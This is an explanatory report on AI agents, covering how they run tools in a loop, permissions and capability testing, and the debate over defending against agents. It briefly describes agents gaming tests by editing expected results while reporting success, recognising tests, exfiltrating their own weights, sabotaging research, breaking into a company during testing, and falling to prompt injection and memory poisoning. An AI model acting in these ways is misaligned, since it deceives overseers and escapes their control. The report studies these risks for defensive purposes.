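# Agentic AI capabilities and the case for understanding them before defending against them

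## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a chat system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out one action after another towards a goal. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same kind of model, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which takes in text and produces text. An agent differs from a chatbot in the software around the model, which turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, changing a file, filling in a web form or paying for something.

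Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output. Many people who build and test agents have concluded that defending against them requires first learning what they can do. Others would rather build defences that don't depend on that knowledge, or keep agents from acting alone. Following this dispute requires some vocabulary and a fairly exact understanding of what an agent does.

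### One run of the loop

In a harmless example, a programmer has a small program that works out how many days a month has. One of its dozen automatic tests fails, so she types a goal for the agent: "One of the tests is failing. Find out why and fix it."

The scaffold (the software around the model, also called a harness) combines her request with standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can invoke with text in a fixed format. In this example, the model has one tool to read a file, one to edit a file and one to run a command. The scaffold sends all this to the model as text, and the model responds with text. The response may include reasoning about where to begin, but the important part is a tool call, in this case a request to run the tests.

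At this point nothing has happened in the world, because a model can only write. The scaffold reads the tool call, checks that the agent has permission, runs the tests and collects what they print: eleven pass, and the twelfth, for February 2024, expected 29 and got 28. The scaffold adds this result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The model's next output asks for the file with the calendar code, and the scaffold supplies it. Then comes an edit to the line that decides which years are leap years, then a second run of the tests. All twelve pass. The model now writes an ordinary message that explains the repair, with no tool call in it, and the scaffold takes that as the signal to stop. (A scaffold can also end a run on blunter grounds, such as a cap on steps or spending. For 20 of their 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way for the user to pause or stop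 the run.)

One instruction from a person has led to five outputs from the model and four actions.

A chat system given the same request cannot open the file, so the programmer pastes in the code and the error message. The reply explains the leap-year mistake and offers a corrected line, which may be identical to the agent's. She reads the line, decides whether to trust it, copies it into the file, runs the tests, and comes back with the next error if there is one. Because she takes each step herself, she has a chance at each one to notice that something looks wrong. With the agent, she may see only the final message, after the file has changed.

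Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a user's expertise limits performance less when no person has to guide the agent's steps. That is a large part of why people want agents, and it applies equally to users with bad intentions.

Some products combine a chat system and an agent. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent uses a single chat window for everything from answering questions to taking actions on live websites, so a user may not foresee which request will lead to a consequential action.

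### Permissions, memory and trajectory

Permissions are the rules about what an agent may do and what it must ask about first. They matter because the tool that runs the calendar tests could also run a command that wipes the disk. A permission might confine the tool to one folder, or require the user's approval before it deletes anything. Agents differ in when they ask. Staufer and colleagues describe command-line agents for developers that ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, doesn't ask for such approval once the user has sent the request.

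Memory is text that the scaffold stores and feeds back to the model, which by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task, from a long-term store that the agent can search later. The risks it lists include "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants material in the store that can influence later runs.

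A trajectory is the full record of one run: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Testers rely on trajectories because the agent's closing message can leave out important details. For example, the agent could truthfully report that all twelve tests now pass whether it corrected the leap-year rule or changed the expected answer in the test file from 29 to 28. Someone has to read the trajectory or compare the files to find out which it did. Ordinary users often can't see the full trajectory. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents, and summaries of the reasoning in another 6.

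### Competence and access

How much an agent can affect depends on how capable its model is and what people have connected it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this combination "efficacy" and illustrate it with two financial systems. One can only recommend trades, while the other executes trades worth millions of dollars, though the same model could power both.

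Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy from 0 to 5 using a grid of how much control an agent has and what kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the real world only through people. An agent with narrow control over physical equipment scores 3, and so does an agent with considerably more control in a mediated setting. An agent that can change a company's live server fits none of the three environments well, because it acts on the real world directly but handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance, and the basic point does not depend on it.

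The same is true of the calendar program. If the agent works on an isolated copy of the code, the worst a mistake is likely to do is break that copy. If the same model has the password to the server that runs the company's billing, the same mistake could stop the bills going out. Security specialists call carelessly granting this much access "Excessive Agency". Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, reports that OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, lists it among the risks of language-model applications and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

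A test of a bare model can therefore miss much of what an agent built on that model will be able to do. Few developers publish safety evaluations of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues found them for only 4 of the 30 agents they examined.

### Can it, would it, and who wants the harm?

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Any agent with an editing tool and modest skill can doctor the test by changing a 29 to a 28, so the capability is hardly in doubt. Its propensity is how often it does this when the honest repair turns out to be hard. A tester measures capability by pushing the agent towards its best performance, and propensity by leaving the choice open and watching what the agent does over many runs.

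Propensity can also differ between an agent and a chatbot built on the same model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models are as chatbots. A model's refusals in conversation are therefore weak evidence that it will refuse as an agent.

Misuse and misalignment differ in where the bad aim comes from. In misuse, a person intends the harm. For example, a thief tells an agent to search a company's network for passwords and copy out the customer records, and the agent may do exactly as instructed. In misalignment, the user is honest but the system acts in a way that nobody wanted, as when the calendar agent rewrites the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities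 in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An ordinary mistake is neither misuse nor misalignment. If the agent misunderstands leap years and makes the program worse, it has failed at the task, though the damage can be just as real.

Misuse by a user and misbehavior by the agent itself need different remedies, so this report treats them separately. A company can ban a thief's account or train its model to refuse his requests, but neither step helps an honest programmer whose agent cheats on a test.

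In some attacks, the person who intends harm is neither the agent's user nor its developer. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page for an honest user may carry them out. This is usually called prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found vulnerabilities of this type in Comet in 2025. Koch therefore treats attacks on other people's agents as a separate channel of risk, alongside criminals who use their own agents and legitimate agents that act wrongly.

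### Degrees of agency

Whether something counts as an agent at all has been a matter of long dispute. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line and described four marks instead. A system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how. The programmer wrote "fix it" and named neither the file nor the fault.
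- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no person in between. The edit went straight into the file.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as twelve passing tests.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long horizon. The calendar agent shows this only faintly, since its whole plan was four actions long.

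Chan, Salganik and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and reading itself. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, could already do this to some extent. In their view, an agent must do more than run automatically. Many factory robots run without an operator, but they act only within the factory and affect only the product they make, so Chan, Salganik and colleagues call them autonomous without calling them agents.

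Critics had objected that talk of machine agency hides the people responsible. Chan, Salganik and colleagues agreed that people are responsible, but kept the term "agent" to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. They held that calling a system an agent does not shift blame away from the humans who built or deployed it.

By 2025 programmers had settled on a shorter definition. Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted the wording "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. This describes the mechanism well, but it would also include a model that calls a calculator twice. Staufer and colleagues used stricter criteria for their catalogue. Among other things, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among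 its tools, have write access to a computer (so that it can change things as well as read them), and cope with instructions that leave much unsaid.

Several authors have also tried to number the degrees, but their scales don't line up. Staufer and colleagues match the "intermediate autonomy" at level 3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale to level 2 of the scale that the catalogue uses. A claim that a product is a "level 4 agent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale is being used.

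### From demonstrations to routine use

In 2023 agents were mostly demonstrations. Auto-GPT, an early scaffold, gave a language model a broad goal and had it produce in turn reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. A year later, Chan, Ezell and colleagues still described agents that sometimes struggled with simple tasks. Of the 30 products in the catalogue, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, found that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited oversight, but that basic errors still limited their usefulness. They also cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. By 2026 agents were common in software work. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes many developers as already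 using them as part of their toolkits, and cites a survey on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents used agents or planned to. The OECD also warns against confusing adoption with maturity.

### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want evaluators to establish what agents can do first, and then to build defences based on the findings. Others favour general resilience, with measures that help whatever agents turn out to be capable of, such as stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can absorb and recover from shocks. A third group would limit autonomy itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless strict containment and alignment conditions hold, and they cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents.

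The cases for understanding agents first, building general resilience and limiting autonomy depend on five questions. Does acting over many steps change the risk, or only speed up what a person with a chatbot could do anyway? Do the tests measure agents' abilities accurately? Do the results arrive before the danger? Do defenders then act on them in time? Do testing and publication add to the danger, given that testers have to draw out the abilities that cause concern? The case for understanding first needs favourable answers to all five. Doubts about the tests or about how fast defenders move favour general resilience, and the case for limiting autonomy is strongest if acting over many steps is itself the source of the danger.

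## The case for learning what agents can do before defending against them

In November 2023 the UK government set up the first state-backed body for testing advanced AI and gave it the mission of minimising surprise. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that developers can build powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe, so the first step is to understand better what the systems can do. The body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), still justifies its testing on the grounds that governments need to understand advanced AI to keep the public safe.

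Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group of 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, had made a fuller case that May in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers and regulators must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to limit the risks. An engineer who designs a crane knows roughly what it can lift, but a language model picks up its abilities in training. Its developer can end up with a model that is skilled at deception or at breaking into computers without having sought either skill, and has to test for such skills because the design doesn't reveal them.

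### The argument step by step

Put as premises, the position looks like this:

1. Safeguards take time to build.
2. The right safeguard depends on what the agent can do.
3. Developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions.
4. Tests can reveal an ability before it does harm.

If all of these are true, developers and governments should find out early what agents can do and plan their defences around the answer.

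The safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused every request to break into a network. The model could be incapable of doing it, or it could be able to do it easily but have learned to refuse. Only the second model needs much protection, both from theft and from users who find a way around the refusals. For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies publish two sets of results, one showing what a model can do before they add safety measures and one showing how well those measures hold up under attack.

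The right defense also depends on the kind of ability. When Anthropic found in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, it gave selected defenders access first. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, judged this approach uniquely effective for cyber risks, because people can use a tool that finds flaws to patch them almost as readily as to exploit them. Other dangers may need a different response, since early access to a model that could help design a pathogen would not give doctors a vaccine in the same way.

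Shevlane and colleagues describe a sequence of tests that could reveal an ability in time to respond to it. Before a large training run, the developer studies earlier models and small experimental ones to try to predict what the large one will be able to do. During the run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay or pause the run to investigate, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. More tests follow before release, and monitoring continues afterwards.

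Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, long-horizon planning and the ability to tell a test from real use. They also suggest that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Extreme harm here means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This rule of thumb lets a developer act on capability alone, without guessing who will use the model or proving what it tends to do. That is useful because they expected comprehensive tests of a model's tendencies to be the hardest to build.

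Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged weak points in this plan. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Anyone who tested it before then without that technique would have underestimated its abilities. Some abilities also appear only in larger models, so tests of smaller ones would not reveal them. Shevlane and colleagues concluded that testing is necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in good results could lead a company to release a risky model.

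### The timing condition

The point about time has a simple arithmetic form. Let $T$ be the date on which an agent could first do the harm, $d$ the time it takes to build the defence, and $k$ the date on which the defenders learn that they need it. If they start work at once, they finish at $k + d$. The defence is therefore ready in time only if

$$k + d \le T, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad k \le T - d.$$

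A group of hospitals might need 18 months to replace equipment it can no longer patch. If criminals will have agents able to exploit that equipment in January 2029, the hospitals have to know by July 2027. Such agents might not exist anywhere by then, in which case the hospitals need a forecast, and testing current agents will help only if somebody can extrapolate from the results.

Rapid progress makes this worse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release of December 2025, said that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, by the time a defence that takes two years to build enters service, agents can complete tasks eight times as long as when the work began. A defender who planned for the agents available at the start would face far more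 capable ones. A year later AISI reported that progress had sped up since April 2026 and that it saw no sign of a slowdown.

Tests also take time to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks). It was the institute's hardest so far, and OpenAI's newest models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A jump like this gives defenders very little notice. They would have had some if a model had first succeeded in one run out of five.

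AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so $T$ may be later for a well-guarded company. But AISI considers its results a lower bound, because better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve them.

### Christiano's argument from understanding

Paul Christiano, one of the 2023 paper's 21 authors, made a broader case in July of that year. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the independent organisation METR, had to decide how much to publish about what language-model agents could and couldn't do. At the team's request, Christiano gave his own reasons for thinking that more public understanding lowers the risk.

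He was mainly worried about underestimating what models can do. How heavily a laboratory should guard its models depends on how much damage a leak would do, which depends on what the models can do now or will soon be able to do. A laboratory that underestimates its model will probably spend too little on guarding it.

Even well-intentioned developers can misjudge what an agent can do. Christiano gives the example of a cautious developer who wrongly believes that a system can't tell a test from the real world. Suppose this developer puts an agent in a simulated company, leaves it an easy opportunity to copy confidential files to an outside server, and watches a thousand runs in which it never does so. The developer concludes that the agent is trustworthy, but if it can recognise the simulation, the developer has learned only how it behaves in simulations. The developer tested the agent's propensity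 carefully, but the result may not apply outside the test because of a mistake about the agent's capabilities. In Christiano's second example, developers wrongly believe that a system can't find a way to undermine human control.

He also expected information about capabilities to strongly influence policy, unless something as dramatic as an AI system taking over a data centre happened first. He thought reckless policies would be harder to defend if the public clearly understood what AI systems can do. People outside the field would learn the most from published results because they know the least about these systems.

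Christiano believed that most of the risk over the following few years came from the possibility of surprise. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration it caused. He called the ratio a wild guess and did not claim his argument was complete. He was also writing mostly about AI takeover, and much less about criminals using agents.

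The argument depends on whether people underrate or overrate agents. If developers and governments mostly overrated agents, accurate information would lead them to take fewer precautions. Christiano could reply that unnecessary precautions waste money, whereas missing ones can be catastrophic. Recent experience in cybersecurity also supports him, since The Jakarta Post reports that the speed of progress surprised even AISI. His claim about precautions therefore seems fairly safe, but his claim about policy is less certain because it requires governments to respond to what they learn.

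### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, considered how much time a warning provides when the threat is misuse by terrorists and criminals. She was responding to people who think the only way to manage catastrophic misuse is to stop dangerous models from spreading. Her example was a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down the parameters of dangerous models and adding technical safeguards against misuse. Toner accepted that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she did not think anyone could keep the means from them indefinitely.

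Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a given level of performance gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. She says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

How well a policy works depends on what it targets. A *frontier target* is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few organisations able to afford the largest training runs. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. The systems that reach it are rare and expensive at first, then multiply. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors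 have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of soil. Controls become more invasive and less effective. Hacking critical infrastructure and engineering a pathogen are both fixed-capability targets, so she expects long-term efforts to restrict access to fail.

That leaves the delay, which she calls the *adaptation buffer*. This is the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. In the notation above, $T$ is now the date when the ability becomes widely available, and the buffer is $T - k$. A defence is feasible if $d$ fits inside the buffer.

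Delaying $T$ or moving $k$ earlier would lengthen the buffer. Toner supports limited efforts to delay $T$, such as keeping the most capable models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Forecasting particular dangerous abilities more clearly would move $k$ earlier, and she commends uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. The buffer can start before the ability exists. After OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun and that work on mitigations should begin too.

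Forecasts of this sort have had some success. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, describes one in *The AI Security Landscape*. In early 2025, security researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. The forecast was good, but a hospital planning its defences needs to know when agents will be able to get into a network like its own, and a coding score doesn't translate directly into that date.

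In cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best new models into defensive software before attackers have equally capable ones, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. In biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, better monitoring of disease, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains. She offers these as sketches, since she is an expert in neither field. Many of them would be useful even if the forecast behind them were wrong in its details, so her position is closer to general resilience than the label "understanding first" might suggest.

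Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Critical infrastructure might prove very hard to overhaul, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. That would be especially bad because the ability would be widespread as soon as anyone learned of it, leaving no buffer.

### When exposure begins

Toner's whole account relies on a gap between the first developer to reach an ability and the people who would abuse it, and for misuse there usually is one. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By November, according to Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, attackers were running agents on cheap open models of this kind.

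An attacker doesn't always have to wait for the open equivalent, though. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a model can be stolen as soon as it exists, and that employees can misuse it inside the company. Once a model is public, outsiders can also try to bypass its safeguards. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system in the institute's December 2025 report, although some now took hours instead of minutes. For attackers with enough skill, the buffer may end on release day or earlier.

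A misaligned agent can do harm without waiting for an attacker to learn how to use it, so exposure begins the first time somebody runs it with tools. METR notes that an agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own parameters out of the company while staff were using it internally, or even during training. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent this. METR still considers such testing "likely a necessary measure", but criticises frameworks that rely on it alone. It wants companies to forecast capabilities before training, avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and monitor agents at work inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for this type of risk than assessments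 of a single model at its release.

Toner likewise acknowledges that her buffer does not cover loss of control to AI systems. People have long experience of adapting to new tools that fall into the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines smarter and more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there.

A tester learns of a danger by running a capable agent with tools, but running the agent is also how the danger starts. In the inequality, a direct test therefore puts $k$ no earlier than $T$, which leaves no time for $d$. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports, for example, that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

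Developers can learn from a weaker predecessor, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend. This works well when abilities grow in small steps, because last month's version is then a fair guide to this month's, but badly when they jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Alternatively, developers can put containment and monitoring in place before the first run, in case the agent is more capable than anyone expects. That is sensible, but it means defending against the agent before knowing what it can do.

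### Is knowledge required, or only useful?

The claim that understanding agents is a precondition for defending against them can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that defenders can't defend against agents at all without knowing what they can do. The weak claim is that knowing this improves defence, because defenders can choose the right measures, start them sooner and waste less money on the wrong ones.

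Some official language sounds like the strong claim. The UK government wrote in 2023 that governments will "only" be able to develop effective policy responses if they understand the technology better. Shevlane and colleagues' "must" sounds similar, but they and METR defend the narrower claim that testing is a necessary part of developing powerful AI responsibly. Christiano's figure of tens of percent is a claim about degree.

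The strong claim is false as it stands. Containment before the first run is one counterexample, and the British response to Zero Energy includes several more. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that advances in AI models change the risk for all organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised them to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, fix vulnerabilities within hours and practise responding to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An organisation could have followed all of it without knowing about GPT-6.2 Astra.

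The new element, according to Haigh, was "the urgency", which fits the weak claim well. The test gave organisations a reason to believe that $T$ was closer than they had thought, so they had to bring forward work they might have spread over several years. The list of measures stayed the same. The timing condition assumes that nobody can start on a defence before learning of the specific need. That assumption fails for defences such as backups and passkeys, which an organisation can start on at any time. Learning of the need late then sets the organisation back only by the work it put off in the meantime.

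For decisions about a particular model, understanding its capabilities first is close to essential. A company can't sensibly decide whether to release a model, how heavily to guard it against theft, or whether to pause its training without some idea of what it can do. Treating every model as dangerous would leave the company with very little to sell. Governments and hospitals mostly have to decide how to divide a limited budget. If knowledge is helpful but not essential, the £66 million a year that AISI receives is justified only if it buys more safety than the same amount spent on patches, backups and monitoring.

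## The case for general defences that do not depend on foresight

A tested backup helps a hospital recover from an attack whether the attacker is a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody has built yet. People who favour general resilience think most protection should work like this, because they expect forecasts of what the next model can do to be late or wrong too often to rely on.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations were slow to adopt them. Their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. It doesn't depend on the comparison, since a criminal can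 use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

### Defending where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to break into a large company by email. The criminal's software reads employees' social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a convincing message and exploits the accounts of those who give away their passwords. A model asked to write one of these messages has no information about whether the request comes from a criminal or a marketing department, because only the attacker's code connects the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse will always be a weak defence against misuse, although it deters casual offenders.

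Proponents of general defences would put the main defences at the point where an attack reaches its target. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access and staff training were developed over decades against human criminals. They can also work against messages written by a model, though they may need strengthening.

The point about missing context is somewhat weaker for agents. An agent that runs the whole campaign has a record of every step, so it has a better chance of recognising the crime than a chatbot that writes one email. But an attacker can split the work among several agents, giving each only a harmless part.

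Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capability tests reveal much about danger. Mary Phuong and colleagues measured whether a model could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success on this test is poor evidence that a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous. More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies that require regulators to establish the risks before deployment are a poor fit for AI.

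Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same downstream defences to help against misaligned agents, because a well-protected power grid is harder to bring down whatever the intruder's aims. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not end up running anything important. That reasoning works for agents that misbehave early, but not for an agent that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it.

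### What earlier security problems suggest

Kapoor and Narayanan make the historical part of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies can release.

When worms spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage, people responded by making software more secure rather than by restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders who reported flaws, through bug bounties, tested software automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching.

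Automated flaw-finders are an even closer parallel to AI agents. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have for years found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should call for extraordinary measures when the much larger step from unaided humans to these tools did not.

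One biological example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences can block such an order whether the customer got the idea from an AI system or a textbook.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They say AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They also accept that evaluating models before deployment, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. This brings them close to the weak claim that understanding agents improves defence, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Because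 open-weight models are only months behind, they think the urgent task is to strengthen the targets.

They acknowledge that governments haven't done so because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and organisations, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. General defences therefore need less forecasting but much more coordination.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of the policy but rejects its premise. It argues that AI is unlike past technologies and that slowing defenders down is especially dangerous for that reason. The case for general defences therefore does not have to depend on the belief that AI will spread slowly.

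### Avoid, defend, remedy

"Resilience" can cover almost anything, so it helps to sort the measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who has them from adaptation measures, which reduce the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

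"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to where a measure interrupts the path from the use of AI to damage. In the paper's running example, a cybercriminal uses AI to write personalised phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. He gets into the company's systems, copies sensitive documents and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to reproduce a weapon.

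- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** accepts that the messages will arrive and tries to stop them working. Staff learn to recognise phishing, software flags suspicious emails, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
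- **Remedy** accepts that the thief got in and limits what follows. The company can keep some false documents among the real ones. Governments can make it less attractive for staff with relevant know-how to work for the foreign state, which may need their help to use what it bought.

A simple formula shows how far these measures depend on foresight. If criminals make $n$ attempts a year, a share $p$ of them succeeds and each success costs $c$ on average, then

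$$\text{expected harm} = n \times p \times c.$$

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts ($n$), defence lowers the share that succeed ($p$) and remedy lowers the cost of each success ($c$). In an invented example, a company faces 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs £500,000, so the expected loss is £10 million a year. Halving all three brings it down to £1.25 million. If agents then let criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss is £12.5 million, compared with £100 million without the measures. The measures still prevent seven-eighths of the damage even though nobody forecast the increase, but the company loses more than it did before it adopted them.

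A more capable agent might also raise $p$ by writing messages that trained staff no longer recognise. That would weaken the defence itself, and the people who planned it would need to find out.

### Limits on an organisation's own agents

Organisations that run agents can limit the damage they can do. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on this, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material.

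In one of their scenarios, an agent installs security patches. To make this easy, the organisation lets it write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that investigators might have needed.

Several of the recommended controls would have helped. Under *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A patching agent without permission to change the firewall logs can't delete them, even if the request sounds innocent. The agencies also want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they specifically mention deleting logs. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend storing logs where the agent can't write to them. Finally, they recommend staged adoption, in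 which an agent starts with little access and autonomy, gets more as experience with it grows, and loses some after a failure.

An agent's permissions need to be checked throughout its work. In another scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of that access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. The agencies therefore want systems to check authorisation at every request and to issue credentials that expire when the job is done.

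Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve every action, either that person tends to become a rubber stamp or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer monitoring, reversible actions and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. The agencies' rule is more workable because it requires approval for only some actions, but it depends on somebody having correctly identified which ones need it.

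Most of these controls work without any estimate of the agent's skill. The agencies still tell developers to evaluate capabilities continuously and to use elicitation to look for unexpected abilities. They also tell developers to check regularly whether an agent can get around its safeguards, since a permission limits an agent only if the agent can't evade it.

### Working out an agent's reach from its code

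An analyst can learn some of what people have connected an agent to by reading the code of its tools, without testing the model.

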